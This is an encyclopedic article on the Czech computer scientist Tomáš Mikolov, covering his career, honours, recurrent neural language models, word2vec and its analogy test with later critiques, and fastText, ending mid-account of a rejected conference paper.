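# Tomáš Mikolov: career, research and public views

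## Posts, collaborators and honours in the public record

Tomáš Mikolov (born in Šumperk in 1982) is a Czech computer scientist who works on language models, programs that assign probabilities to the next word in a text. He is known mainly for word2vec, the methods and software that he and his colleagues at Google released in 2013 for turning words into lists of numbers. He is also known for his earlier neural networks for predicting text and for fastText, a later library from Facebook.

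### Language models and their scores

A language model uses the words so far to estimate how likely each possible next word is. After "she poured the milk into the", a good model gives "glass" and "bowl" a fair share of the probability and "parliament" almost none. Long before chatbots existed, speech recognisers used such models to choose between words that sound the same, such as "two" and "too".

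For decades most engineers used n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences. A trigram model (n = 3) uses only the previous two words. If its training text contains "into the" 1,000 times and "into the bowl" 20 times, it gives "bowl" a raw probability of 2% after "into the". An earlier word such as "milk" has no effect. The counts for "bowl" also don't affect the estimate for "dish", although the two words appear in similar contexts. A sequence that never occurs in the training text has a count of zero, so engineers add correction rules, known as smoothing, to give it some probability.

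A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Mikolov's early models were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, so an earlier word can, at least in principle, still affect the prediction three words later. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a word vector or embedding. Training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so what the network learns about "bowl" carries over to "dish".

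Researchers in this field mostly rely on two scores. One is word error rate, which is used for speech recognition. It is the number of words the recogniser substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. A recogniser that substitutes one word and leaves out another in a ten-word sentence has a word error rate of 20%.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, with no speech involved. The tester runs the model over a text it has not seen and notes the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of N words,

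perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives each correct word in an N-word text a probability of 1/100, the product of the probabilities is (1/100)^N, and raising it to the power −1/N gives a perplexity of 100. Guessing blindly among 100 equally likely words would give the same result. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a two-word text with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 also has a perplexity of 100. A single probability of zero makes the perplexity infinite, which is one reason n-gram models need smoothing. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both predicted the same text with the same vocabulary.

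### Brno, three visits and Google

Mikolov earned his doctorate at Brno University of Technology (BUT) with the 2012 thesis *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*. His Brno colleagues Martin Karafiát, Lukáš Burget and Jan Černocký co-wrote the 2010 paper that presented his recurrent model. BUT gave Černocký the rector's silver medal in 2016, partly for running the speech research group at the Faculty of Information Technology.

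Mikolov did much of his doctoral work at other institutions. In 2010 he spent six months at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Sanjeev Khudanpur, the fifth author of the 2010 paper, and Frederick Jelinek, who had earlier led IBM's work on statistical speech recognition, supported the visit. Mikolov also spent a few months at the Université de Montréal in the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, who had been building neural language models since the early 2000s. He then spent three months at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where he worked on recurrent language models with Geoffrey Zweig. He, Zweig and Wen-tau Yih also studied the word vectors inside these models and published their findings in 2013.

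After finishing his thesis in 2012, he moved to California to join Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. He wrote the first word2vec paper with Kai Chen, Greg Corrado and Jeffrey Dean, and Ilya Sutskever joined them for the second. He also worked with Sutskever and Quoc Le on matching word vectors across languages to expand translation dictionaries. In 2014, he and Le extended the approach from single words to sentences and whole documents with a method called Paragraph Vector.

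Mikolov almost certainly worked at Microsoft Research before Google Brain, since his joint Microsoft report with Zweig is from July 2012. Aspen Institute CE's *Tomáš Mikolov* (2020) gives this order. CIIRC CTU's *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC*, which announced his later post in Prague, says he went to Google Brain after his doctorate and then to Microsoft Research. RICAIP's *Tomáš Mikolov* also puts Google first, but in the same words as the Prague announcement, so it adds no independent support. The announcement is good evidence about CIIRC's own hiring but much weaker evidence about his jobs at other companies years before.

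### Facebook and the return to Prague

Mikolov joined Facebook AI Research in 2014 and worked in New York, then for a year in Paris. CIIRC CTU keeps a publication list for his Prague research group that goes back to 2015. Armand Joulin, Piotr Bojanowski and Édouard Grave appear on it repeatedly as his co-authors during the Facebook years. Mikolov and these three wrote the papers behind fastText, a 2016 library that classifies text and builds word vectors from pieces of words. He also wrote *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* with Joulin and the linguist Marco Baroni in 2015. Germán Kruszewski, a co-author from 2017, was still publishing with him in 2021, after Mikolov had left Facebook.

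Accounts differ on whether Mikolov left Facebook in 2019 or 2020. CIIRC CTU gave no end date but described him in spring 2020 as coming from Facebook, which fits 2020 better, though there may have been a gap of a few months between the two jobs. His research had begun to shift before the move. In November 2019 he already had a paper on evolving structures in complex systems with Hugo Cisneros and Josef Šivic, who were both later his co-authors in Prague.

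He then joined the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), part of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). His start date is recorded as both April and May 2020. April is the better choice because the institute gave that month in its announcement. The May date probably comes from the English version of the announcement, which is dated 11 May.

Mikolov took one of three new research positions created and funded through RICAIP, a Czech-German project for research on AI and robotics in industrial production. He told CIIRC CTU that Jan Šedivý had first invited him, and that he had also been in touch with two other scientists, Josef Urban and Šivic, from the start. One of his reasons for coming home was public transport, which he thought was much better in Prague than in New York. He expected to have a group of about five within a year or two. In March 2021, RICAIP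 described him as the holder of its tenure-track position.

That group studies how complexity might evolve in simulated systems and has also worked on language models. Apart from Šivic, Mikolov's most frequent co-authors in these years are Cisneros, David Herel and Barbora Hudcová, a doctoral student in the group.

His current position at the institute is unclear. CIIRC CTU's *Foundational AI Group* and ÚFAL's *Tomáš Mikolov*, a page at Charles University's institute of linguistics, both list him as head of the group, while the RICAIP profile lists him as on a leave of absence. All three pages are undated. One hint is that the group's publication list includes several papers by Mikolov from 2024 but none from 2025, the year he turned to a company of his own.

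### BottleCap AI

The company is BottleCap AI, a Prague start-up that tries to make large language models cheaper to train and run. Records conflict on its founding date too. According to *BottleCap AI*, an entry in Seedtable's start-up database, Mikolov, Jaroslav Beck and David Herel founded the company in 2024. But in a post of 13 May 2025, BottleCap AI announced that it had started "one month ago", in April 2025. The company is the better authority on its own founding, and it wrote the post within weeks of the event. Some planning may well have happened in 2024, but the Seedtable entry contains no evidence of it.

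Mikolov is chief scientific officer. Beck, the chief executive, co-founded Beat Games, the studio behind the virtual-reality game *Beat Saber*, and sold it to Facebook (now Meta) in 2019. He and Mikolov first funded the company themselves, before the investment firm 20VC led a $7.5 million seed round. Herel, Mikolov's co-author from CIIRC, is senior scientist and head of development. He and Mikolov had already founded an algorithmic trading venture.

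The record is less clear on who founded BottleCap AI. The company credits Beck and Mikolov with the initial funding, while Seedtable adds Herel. In September 2026, the Czech technology journalist Jan Sedlák named Mikolov, Beck and Stanislav Fořt as the people behind the company in *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model*. He may have meant the people leading it by then rather than its founders.

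### Honours

Mikolov has received four main honours, one international and three Czech. Each is good evidence that the awarding body thought his work important at the time, but not of who had which idea first. Prize juries do not go through drafts and emails to establish that, and they tend to give their reasons in a single sentence.

The first was the Neuron award for a major scientific discovery, in the computer science category. The Neuron fund, a private Czech foundation that supports science, gave it to him for his work in artificial intelligence. Aspen Institute CE dates the award to 2018 and CIIRC CTU to the start of 2019. Neither organisation gave the award, so neither is a more authoritative source for the date. Both dates could be right if the fund presented its 2018 prize early the next year.

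In 2023 NeurIPS, one of the main international conferences on machine learning, gave its Test of Time award to the second word2vec paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. The award recognises a paper from ten years earlier that has had lasting influence. This one had more than 40,000 citations, according to CIIRC CTU's notice, *The NeurIPS Test of Time Award for Tomáš Mikolov and his team*. The notice focuses on Mikolov, then a team leader at the institute, but the award is for the paper and does not divide the credit among its five authors (Mikolov, Sutskever, Chen, Corrado and Dean).

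On 21 November 2024, Mikolov received the main prize at the Czech AI Awards for his long-term contribution to the field. The Czech National AI Platform organises the awards, and a jury of experts chose that year's winners from 134 nominations. CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov received the AI Award 2024 for his long-term contribution* (2024) describes him as a pioneer of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw text without labels added by people, for example by predicting the next word, which the text itself supplies. ELLIS's *Tomáš Mikolov Receives AI Awards 2024 for Lifetime Contribution to AI* (2024) calls the prize a lifetime achievement award, although he was only 42. Mikolov is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

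Mikolov's most recent honour is the Medal of Merit, which President Petr Pavel gave him in the Vladislav Hall at Prague Castle on 28 October 2026, the Czech national holiday. Sedlák reported in *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům* that the medal was for services to the state in science and technology. Sedlák added that Mikolov's work is largely behind the present development of AI, but this is the journalist's judgement and not part of the medal's stated grounds. BUT claimed two of the evening's recipients as its graduates, Mikolov and Filip Maleňák, who created a mobile app for calling an ambulance. Pavel honoured 51 people in all, according to Respekt's *Prezident vyznamenal Čáslavskou, Formana, Dienstbiera, Topola či Tučkovou* (2026). They included another figure from Czech AI, Olga Štěpánková, who pioneered the systematic teaching of the subject in the country.

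## Experiments on predicting the next word

When Mikolov began his doctoral work in Brno, the short window of n-gram models was still a problem. His thesis, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (2012), gave the example "the sky above our heads is blue". The last word depends on "sky", five words back, but a 4-gram model predicts it from only "our heads is". A longer window doesn't help much, because the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with its length and most of them never appear in any training text.

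The other weakness of n-gram counts is that they treat similar words as unrelated. Researchers already knew that neural networks could address this. In 1990 Jeff Elman trained a small recurrent network on sentences from an artificial grammar. About a decade later Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues built what Mikolov considered the first serious neural model of real text. It was a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without a loop, and it predicted the next word from the vectors of the last few words. The designer still had to fix the number of preceding words in advance, usually at five to ten. Holger Schwenk then showed that such networks improved speech recognisers that were already good.

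Mikolov had tried a neural model in his master's thesis, *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition in Czech* (2007), and reported a perplexity reduction of around 20% on spoken Czech. He wrote that his doctoral work was based on Bengio's. His supervisor, Černocký, also wrote in *Recommendation for the defense of Ph.D. thesis* in June 2012 that Jelinek, Khudanpur and Bengio had largely inspired, advised and criticised the scientific part of the work. Černocký, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on the recurrent model, won the Czech national prize Česká hlava in November 2026 for computer speech processing, according to Novinky.cz's *Ceny Česká hlava získali odborníci za výzkum lidské řeči, imunity i historie*.

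### The recurrent model

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, replaced the fixed window with a loop, using the simple design that Elman had introduced. At each step t the network receives the current word and its own internal state from the step before. The word comes in as w(t), a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The previous state, s(t−1), is a list of usually 30 to 500 numbers. In the notation of the thesis, the network computes

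s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

U, W and V are tables of adjustable weights. Since w(t) contains a single 1, multiplying it by U picks out one column of U, which is the word's vector. W carries information from the previous state. The function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps each sum to a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers make up the new state s(t).

V then converts the new state into one raw score for every word in the vocabulary. The last function, g, is called softmax, and it turns those scores into probabilities:

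g(z_m) = e^(z_m) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The results are all above zero and add up to 1, so the model needs no separate smoothing. In the sentence about the sky, the word "sky" changes the network's state, and each later word changes it again. If enough of the effect of "sky" remains when the network processes "is", "blue" gets a higher probability. Researchers don't have to fix in advance how many earlier words can affect the prediction.

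### Training and the cost of a large vocabulary

After each prediction, the training program subtracts the network's probabilities from the correct values (1 for the word that came next, 0 for all others) and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Mikolov's networks usually needed 10 to 20 passes through the training text.

In the 2010 version the correction covered only the current step, so nothing in the training pushed the network to store information for later. If it did, Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, this was "more by luck than by design". They added backpropagation through time, an older method that treats the last few steps as a stack of linked networks and passes the error back through all of them. This lowered perplexity from 137 to 123 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of Wall Street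 Journal text, compared with 141 for a feedforward network. Four or five steps back were enough, partly because the error signal tends to fade. In rare cases it grows very large instead and ruins the weights, so Mikolov limited it to between -15 and 15.

Training was slow mainly because of the output layer. For a state of H numbers and a vocabulary of V words, the work per word is proportional to H × H + H × V. With H = 200 and V = 10,000, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 2 million, so about 98% of the work goes into scoring the vocabulary. Bengio's team had the same problem. One pass over 14 million words took them almost a week on 40 processors. In 2010 Mikolov's largest networks took several weeks to train on 6.4 million words.

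The 2011 paper reduced this cost by sorting words into classes. The network first predicts the class c of the next word and then the word within that class:

P(word | s) = P(c | s) × P(word | c, s)

The training text supplies the right word, so during training the program only has to score the classes and the words in that word's class. Joshua Goodman had used this trick for a different kind of model, and Ahmad Emami had proposed something similar for neural networks. Mikolov's version was simpler because it sorted words into classes by frequency alone. With 20 classes, each covers about 5% of the running text. On the Penn Treebank, the first class contains just "the", while the last classes hold thousands of rare words. Most training steps take little computation because common words are in very small classes.

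With 100 classes, one pass through the Penn Treebank took 9 minutes instead of 154. But perplexity rose from 123 to 136, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from backpropagation through time. Mikolov and colleagues described this as a small loss of accuracy, which seems an understatement, though the time saved could go into training a larger network. Training on large texts was still slow, and could take weeks for 200 million words according to *Accelerating RNN training* (2013). Graphics processors were hard to use because the weights changed after every example.

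### Newspaper speech and recorded meetings

For the speech tests in the 2010 paper, a recogniser produced its 100 best guesses for each sentence and the language models re-ranked them. The baseline was a 5-gram model with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best standard method. In the first comparison both kinds of model learned from the same 6.4 million words of newspaper text. These are the results on the Wall Street Journal development set:

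| Model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram baseline | 221 | 13.5% |
| One recurrent network (250 units) | 173 | 12.3% |
| The same network with the 5-gram model | 155 | 11.7% |
| Three networks that keep learning during the test, with the 5-gram model | 121 | 11.1% |

The abstract reports reductions of 18% in word error rate, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table, and around 50% in perplexity. Both results required a mixture of networks. A single network reduced word error rate by 9% and perplexity by 22%.

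The team also compared a mixture of three networks and a 5-gram model with a 5-gram baseline, this time using 37 million words for the 5-gram models. They reported a 12% reduction in errors on the development set, but researchers normally use a development set to choose their settings, so the separate evaluation set is the better guide. On that set, the word error rate fell by 10%, from 17.2% to 15.5%. When the networks kept learning during the test, it was only 5% lower than the baseline, probably because the sentences in the evaluation set did not follow one another.

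A harder test was RT05, a set of recorded meetings from an evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. The recogniser was already well tuned, and with an n-gram model built from more than 1.3 billion words it had a word error rate of 24.1%. One recurrent network, trained on just 5.4 million words of meetings and telephone calls, scored 24.2%, compared with 25.7% for a 5-gram model built from the same 5.4 million words. Combining the large n-gram model with one network lowered the error rate to 22.9%. Using three networks gave the best result, 22.8%, a relative reduction of about 5%. This reduction is smaller than in the newspaper test but more convincing, because many methods that improve a weak recogniser don't improve a strong one.

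By the time of the thesis, Mikolov could train on all 37 million words of the newspaper text. One network lowered the word error rate on the evaluation set from 17.2% to 14.5%, and three together lowered it to 13.9%. The advantage over the 5-gram model also grew with the amount of text, from an 11% reduction in errors at 675,000 words to 16% at 37 million (both on the development set, with the network combined with the 5-gram model). This was important because Goodman had found that the benefits of several other advanced methods shrank as the data grew. The network needed a larger state as the text grew, because with a state of constant size its advantage shrank too.

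### One network and many on the Penn Treebank

The thesis contains a much broader comparison on the Penn Treebank. The training set has only 930,000 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. But many researchers had prepared the data in exactly the same way, and several gave Mikolov their results, so he could compare and combine their models directly.

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5-gram | 141.2 |
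| Feedforward neural network | 140.2 |
| 5-gram with cache | 125.7 |
| One recurrent network | 124.7 |
| One recurrent network with 5-gram | 105.7 |
| Up to 20 recurrent networks | 102.1 |
| All models combined | 83.5 |
| Best combination in the thesis | 78.8 |

A cache raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. This simple addition brought the 5-gram model's perplexity within about one point of the recurrent network's. The network was still the best single neural model in the comparison, and it combined well with the others. Adding the 5-gram model and a cache lowered its perplexity to 97.5.

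A single network accounts for only about a quarter of the 44% reduction in perplexity from 141.2 to 78.8. Much of the rest came from averaging networks that started from different random weights, because their somewhat different mistakes partly cancel out. The best combination also included models by other researchers, as well as networks that kept learning during the test. Still, removing the recurrent networks raised the perplexity of all models combined from 83.5 to 92.0.

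Mikolov thought that percentage reductions in perplexity made progress look larger than it was. He preferred entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode each word, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. The 44% reduction in perplexity is an 11.8% reduction in entropy, which was still more than twice the best improvement previously published on the same data.

### The toolkit and the model with Zweig

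Černocký said that Mikolov strongly criticised papers that use obscure data and weak baselines to make their results look good. In response, Mikolov released his own code as a toolkit, which he, Kombrink and colleagues presented in *RNNLM* in 2011. It was written in plain C/C++ and needed no outside libraries. Users could train recurrent models, measure their perplexity, re-rank a speech recogniser's guesses and generate random text. Several laboratories had used it by mid-2012, according to Černocký, and the developers of Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, built support for it into their system.

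Mikolov, Ilya Sutskever and others proposed splitting rare words into smaller pieces so that no word would fall outside the model's vocabulary. The ICASSP conference rejected their paper in 2012, but the toolkit's page at Brno University of Technology lists it.

Huang, Zweig and Dumoulin noted in *Cache Based Recurrent Neural Network Language Model Inference* that these networks were usually used for re-ranking because they took too much computation for a recogniser's first pass. In his thesis, Mikolov tried to get around this by having a network generate 15 billion words and building an ordinary n-gram model from them. On one Wall Street Journal test, combining this model with the standard 5-gram model lowered the word error rate from 16.6% to 16.0%. Using the network itself gave 13.7%, so most of the benefit was lost in the conversion.

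At Microsoft Research, Mikolov worked with Geoffrey Zweig on the network's poor memory for distant words. Mikolov and Zweig (2012), in *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, added a third input, a list of numbers c(t) that describes the topic of the preceding text:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1) + F c(t))

y(t) = g(V s(t) + G c(t))

F and G are two more tables of weights. In the Penn Treebank tests, c(t) covered the last 50 words. To compute it, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They then multiplied together the topic probabilities of those words and rescaled the result. Because c(t) supplied the topic, the network no longer had to learn to keep it in its state.

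This lowered the perplexity of a single network on the Penn Treebank from 124.7 to 113.7. A variant with a different topic method reached 110.3 alone and 72.9 when combined with all the other models. The benefit was much smaller in speech recognition. For a network with 200 units, perplexity on the Wall Street Journal development set fell from 89 to 84, but the word error rate on the evaluation set fell only from 14.7% to 14.6%.

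### Prediction, understanding and scale

This mismatch is not surprising, because perplexity tests normally supply the correct preceding words, while a recogniser has to work from its own output, which may contain mistakes. Mikolov also warned that noise alone can change word error rates on small test sets by half a percentage point, so a difference of 0.1 points means very little. The larger differences are good evidence that his networks predicted these kinds of text better than the n-gram models.

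Experiments on predicting the next word are not evidence that a model understands text. Mikolov gave the example of a text with lines such as "apple is apple", "ball is ball" and "sun is sun". A person can easily complete "novel is", but he argued that neither n-gram models nor the neural networks of the time could represent even this pattern efficiently. He also thought it unrealistically hard to build a model that understood text as people do just by training it on huge amounts of text.

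The tests also couldn't show what would happen at a much larger scale. The largest models in the thesis learned from about 400 million words, and on a strong IBM recogniser they reduced errors by over 10% compared with the best n-gram model. Some people were already arguing that AI needed far more data and computers orders of magnitude more powerful. Mikolov wrote "I find this doubtful" and called for methods better at discovering patterns. Later progress depended on better methods and on far more data and computing power than he expected.

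The new method was the transformer, a network introduced in 2017 that can draw on earlier words directly instead of compressing them into one running state. It is also easier to train on many processors at once. By 2021 transformers had largely replaced recurrent language models outside speech recognition, according to *Attention-based Contextual Language Model Adaptation for Speech Recognition* (2021), although recurrent networks still dominated some types of recogniser. Today's leading language models are transformers, and Mikolov's scores are of historical interest. Most of today's models still learn first by predicting the next piece of text, as Mikolov's did.

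## Tests of word vectors and the dispute over credit

Mikolov's recurrent networks learned a vector for each word as a by-product of predicting text. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that the difference between two of these vectors often captures the relation between the words. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so "king − man + woman" gives a vector very close to "queen".

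Vectors of just two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that

man = (1, −2), woman = (1, 2), king = (5, −2), queen = (5, 3)

Then king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, −2 + 2 + 2) = (5, 2). No word has exactly this vector, so the program looks for the word with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Queen" scores 0.99, "woman" 0.75 and "king" 0.72, so the answer is "queen".

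Mikolov described the first demonstration in a January 2023 interview, TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*. Zweig thought adding and subtracting word vectors was a silly idea until Mikolov, who had already checked the result, showed him the computer returning "queen". They then tried verb tenses and plurals, with mixed success. The vectors correctly answered almost 40% of the grammatical analogies in the published paper, far above chance because the answer could be any word in the vocabulary.

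### Two simple training tasks

When Mikolov joined Google Brain, several colleagues were training full language models just to get the word vectors. He thought this was wasteful, since nearly all the computation went into parts of the model they threw away. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) replaced the language model with two simpler tasks.

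The continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, and uses the average to predict the missing word. Skip-gram does the reverse, using one word, such as "milk", to predict each of its neighbours, such as "poured" and "bowl".

Both tasks take little computation because the models leave out the hidden layer, which sits between the word vectors and the output in a feedforward network. In a feedforward model with ten context words, vectors of 100 numbers and a hidden layer of 500 units, the hidden layer alone uses 10 × 100 × 500 = 500,000 weights for each training word. The output layer needs only about 500 × 20 = 10,000, even with a million-word vocabulary, if the program uses hierarchical softmax, which arranges the words in a binary tree and reaches the right one through about 20 two-way choices. With the same settings,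 CBOW uses about 3,000 weights, roughly 170 times fewer than the feedforward model. Skip-gram uses about 21,000 because it makes a separate prediction for each neighbour. Mikolov and his co-authors accepted that these models might represent the data less precisely, in exchange for training on far more text.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, then introduced negative sampling, which replaces the tree with an even simpler task. The program sees a real pair of neighbouring words along with k random words, and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. For each real pair, it adjusts the vectors to increase

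log σ(v′_O · v_I) + Σ_{i=1…k} E[log σ(−v′_i · v_I)]

Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the input word and v′ for when it is a neighbour. v_I belongs to the input word, v′_O to its real neighbour and v′_i to the i-th random word. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. E is the average over random draws, and σ, the function f from Mikolov's recurrent network, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training raises the product for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. With k = 5, the program scores six words instead of the whole vocabulary.

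The team also found by experiment that the random words should come up in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. A word 10,000 times as common as another then comes up only 1,000 times as often. Another trick, subsampling, drops many occurrences of very common words from the training text. A word that makes up 5% of the text, roughly the share of "the", loses almost 99% of its occurrences.

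### The analogy test

The first word2vec paper introduced a test for comparing methods, with 8,869 semantic questions (such as capitals, currencies and family relations) and 10,675 syntactic ones (such as plurals and past tenses). The team wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities and their states. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym counts as wrong.

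In the fairest comparison, all four methods learned vectors of 640 numbers from the same 320 million words:

| Method | Semantic accuracy | Syntactic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The recurrent network had taken about eight weeks to train on one processor. A skip-gram model with 300 numbers per word trained on 783 million words in three days on one processor and scored 53.3% overall. The largest skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word, trained on 6 billion words of Google News in about 2.5 days on 125 processor cores and scored 65.6%. A feedforward model with only 100 numbers per word took 14 days on 180 cores and scored 50.8%.

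The paper also reports that vectors published by other groups scored at most 12.3%. This comparison is much less useful, because those groups had trained on fewer than a billion words, and some on only 37 million. Google's own feedforward model, an older design, scored 43.2% with just 50 numbers per word when trained on 6 billion words, so much of the gap probably came from the amount of text.

For the second paper, the team trained skip-gram vectors of 300 numbers on a billion words of news:

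| Training method | Time | Accuracy | Time with subsampling | Accuracy with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling, k = 5 | 38 min | 59% | 14 min | 60% |
| Negative sampling, k = 15 | 97 min | 61% | 36 min | 61% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 41 min | 47% | 21 min | 55% |

Mikolov and his co-authors wrote that subsampling made the vectors significantly more accurate. On this test it did so only with hierarchical softmax, although it made training faster with every method. Training time had fallen from days to minutes since the first paper, and much of the drop was also due to better code, which by then ran on several processor cores at once.

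The second paper also treated common phrases such as "Toronto Maple Leafs" as single words. A model trained on about 33 billion words answered 72% of a separate set of phrase analogies correctly. Adding two words' vectors sometimes gave a meaningful result too. The sum for "Czech" and "currency" was closest to "koruna". But the first paper's examples include some clear mistakes, such as "plutonium" for the chemical symbol of uranium and "Medvedev" for Putin's first name.

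Skip-gram also did worse than recurrent language models at filling in a missing word. On a test of 1,040 sentences with five options each, it chose correctly 48.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a combination of recurrent models. Adding skip-gram to that combination raised the score to 58.9%.

### How much the scores prove

The standard analogy test doesn't allow the three words in the question as answers. If "man" and "woman" in the earlier example were closer together, at (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), the arithmetic would give (5, −1). The nearest word would be "king", with a similarity of 0.98. "Queen", at 0.74, would be the answer only because the rule excludes the other three words.

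Both word2vec papers disclosed this rule, and Mikolov said in the 2023 interview that without it "you would often end where you started". Picking the right word from a very large vocabulary is still an achievement, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the arithmetic produced a vector close to that word's. In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen showed that for some relations, such as singular to plural, simply taking the nearest neighbour of the third word often gives the right answer. Word vectors also did worse on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, than on Mikolov's own test.

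Another objection is about where the advantage came from. Researchers had long built word vectors from tables of how often words occur together. As Ruder, in *On word embeddings*, explained, many people thought word2vec beat these older methods because it was a neural network or because it learned by prediction. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is itself a way of compressing such a table. If the vectors are long enough, training leads to

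v_w · v′_c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The fraction is how often words w and c occur together, relative to what chance would predict. If "milk" and "poured" occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts and k is 5, the product should be log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39. In practice, the vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry in the table, so they only approximate it. CBOW generally has no such target, according to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026).

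In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan followed this up by giving the older counting methods settings borrowed from word2vec, and much of word2vec's lead disappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that prediction is inherently better than counting, but a weaker criticism of word2vec, since finding good settings was part of the work. The second word2vec paper had listed the subsampling rate and the size of the context window among the choices that mattered most. Word2vec could also learn directly from a stream of text, without first building a huge table of counts.

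### Why the arithmetic works

None of this explained why simple addition can capture relations between words. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, started from several known facts. The analogies already appear in the few strongest patterns of the co-occurrence table, and they get clearer when researchers take the logarithm of its entries. They also survive the removal from the text of all the word pairs in a relation, such as "king" with "queen", so the model can't be memorising the pairs. Korchinski and colleagues proposed that words have underlying yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, each of which affects which other words appear nearby. In their account, the attributes' effects on these probabilities multiply, so their effects on the logarithms add, and changing one attribute shifts the vector by about the same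 amount whatever the word.

Also in 2025, Dhruva Karkada, a co-author of that paper, and three colleagues worked out exact equations for the training of a simplified version of word2vec. Starting from very small vectors, the model learns one pattern at a time, strongest first, until it runs out of dimensions. On Wikipedia text, the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics. The simplified version's training and test results were very close to those of word2vec itself. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found a similar structure in a simplified model of next-word prediction, where concepts emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text. In these theories, the king–queen result comes more from the statistics of language than from anything special about Mikolov's algorithm.

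### Translation, documents and pieces of words

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever found in 2013 that word vectors are arranged similarly in different languages. They took the vectors x of about 5,000 English words and the vectors z of their Spanish translations, and chose a matrix W to minimize the sum of ‖Wx − z‖². To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and found the Spanish word with the nearest vector. The first choice was right 33% of the time, and the right word was among the top five 51% of the time, compared with 13% and 24% for matching words by spelling. The method couldn't translate whole sentences.

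In 2014, Le and Mikolov's Paragraph Vector gave each document its own vector, which the model uses with the word vectors to predict words in that document. For a new document, the model keeps the word vectors fixed and adjusts only the document's vector. Le and Mikolov reported 92.6% accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Later that year Mikolov, Grégoire Mesnil, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Bengio wrote that they could match this figure only when they didn't shuffle the training and test data, and that they considered the result invalid. The method remained in wide use as doc2vec.

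The first word2vec paper noted that its models had no information about the structure of words. Facebook's fastText library addressed this by giving vectors to short sequences of characters. With sequences of three characters, including the markers < and > for the start and end of a word, "milk" becomes <mi, mil, ilk and lk>. The word's vector is the sum of the vectors of these pieces, plus one for the whole word. If "milky" never appears in the training text, word2vec has no vector for it, but fastText can build one from <mi, mil, ilk, lky and ky>, the first three of which also occur in "milk".

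FastText's best-known speed figures are for its text classifier. The Facebook team reported training it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor, then using it to sort half a million sentences into 312,000 categories in less than a minute. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues later released ready-made vectors that, by their account, beat the best existing ones by a large margin (*Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, 2017). They credited a combination of known tricks that people rarely used together, which fits the finding that settings matter a great deal.

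### The rejected paper

Mikolov gave his own history of this work in the 2023 interview and again in a Facebook post that December, the day after the second word2vec paper received its NeurIPS award. In the post, which CIIRC quoted in part, he recalled that the first ICLR conference had rejected the original paper in 2013. In the interview, he said that Bengio had invited him to submit it and that he wrote it over the Christmas holidays. One reviewer complained that the model ignored word order, and another wanted more discussion of papers that had come out after Mikolov's early work. He said the conference accepted around 70% of submissions.

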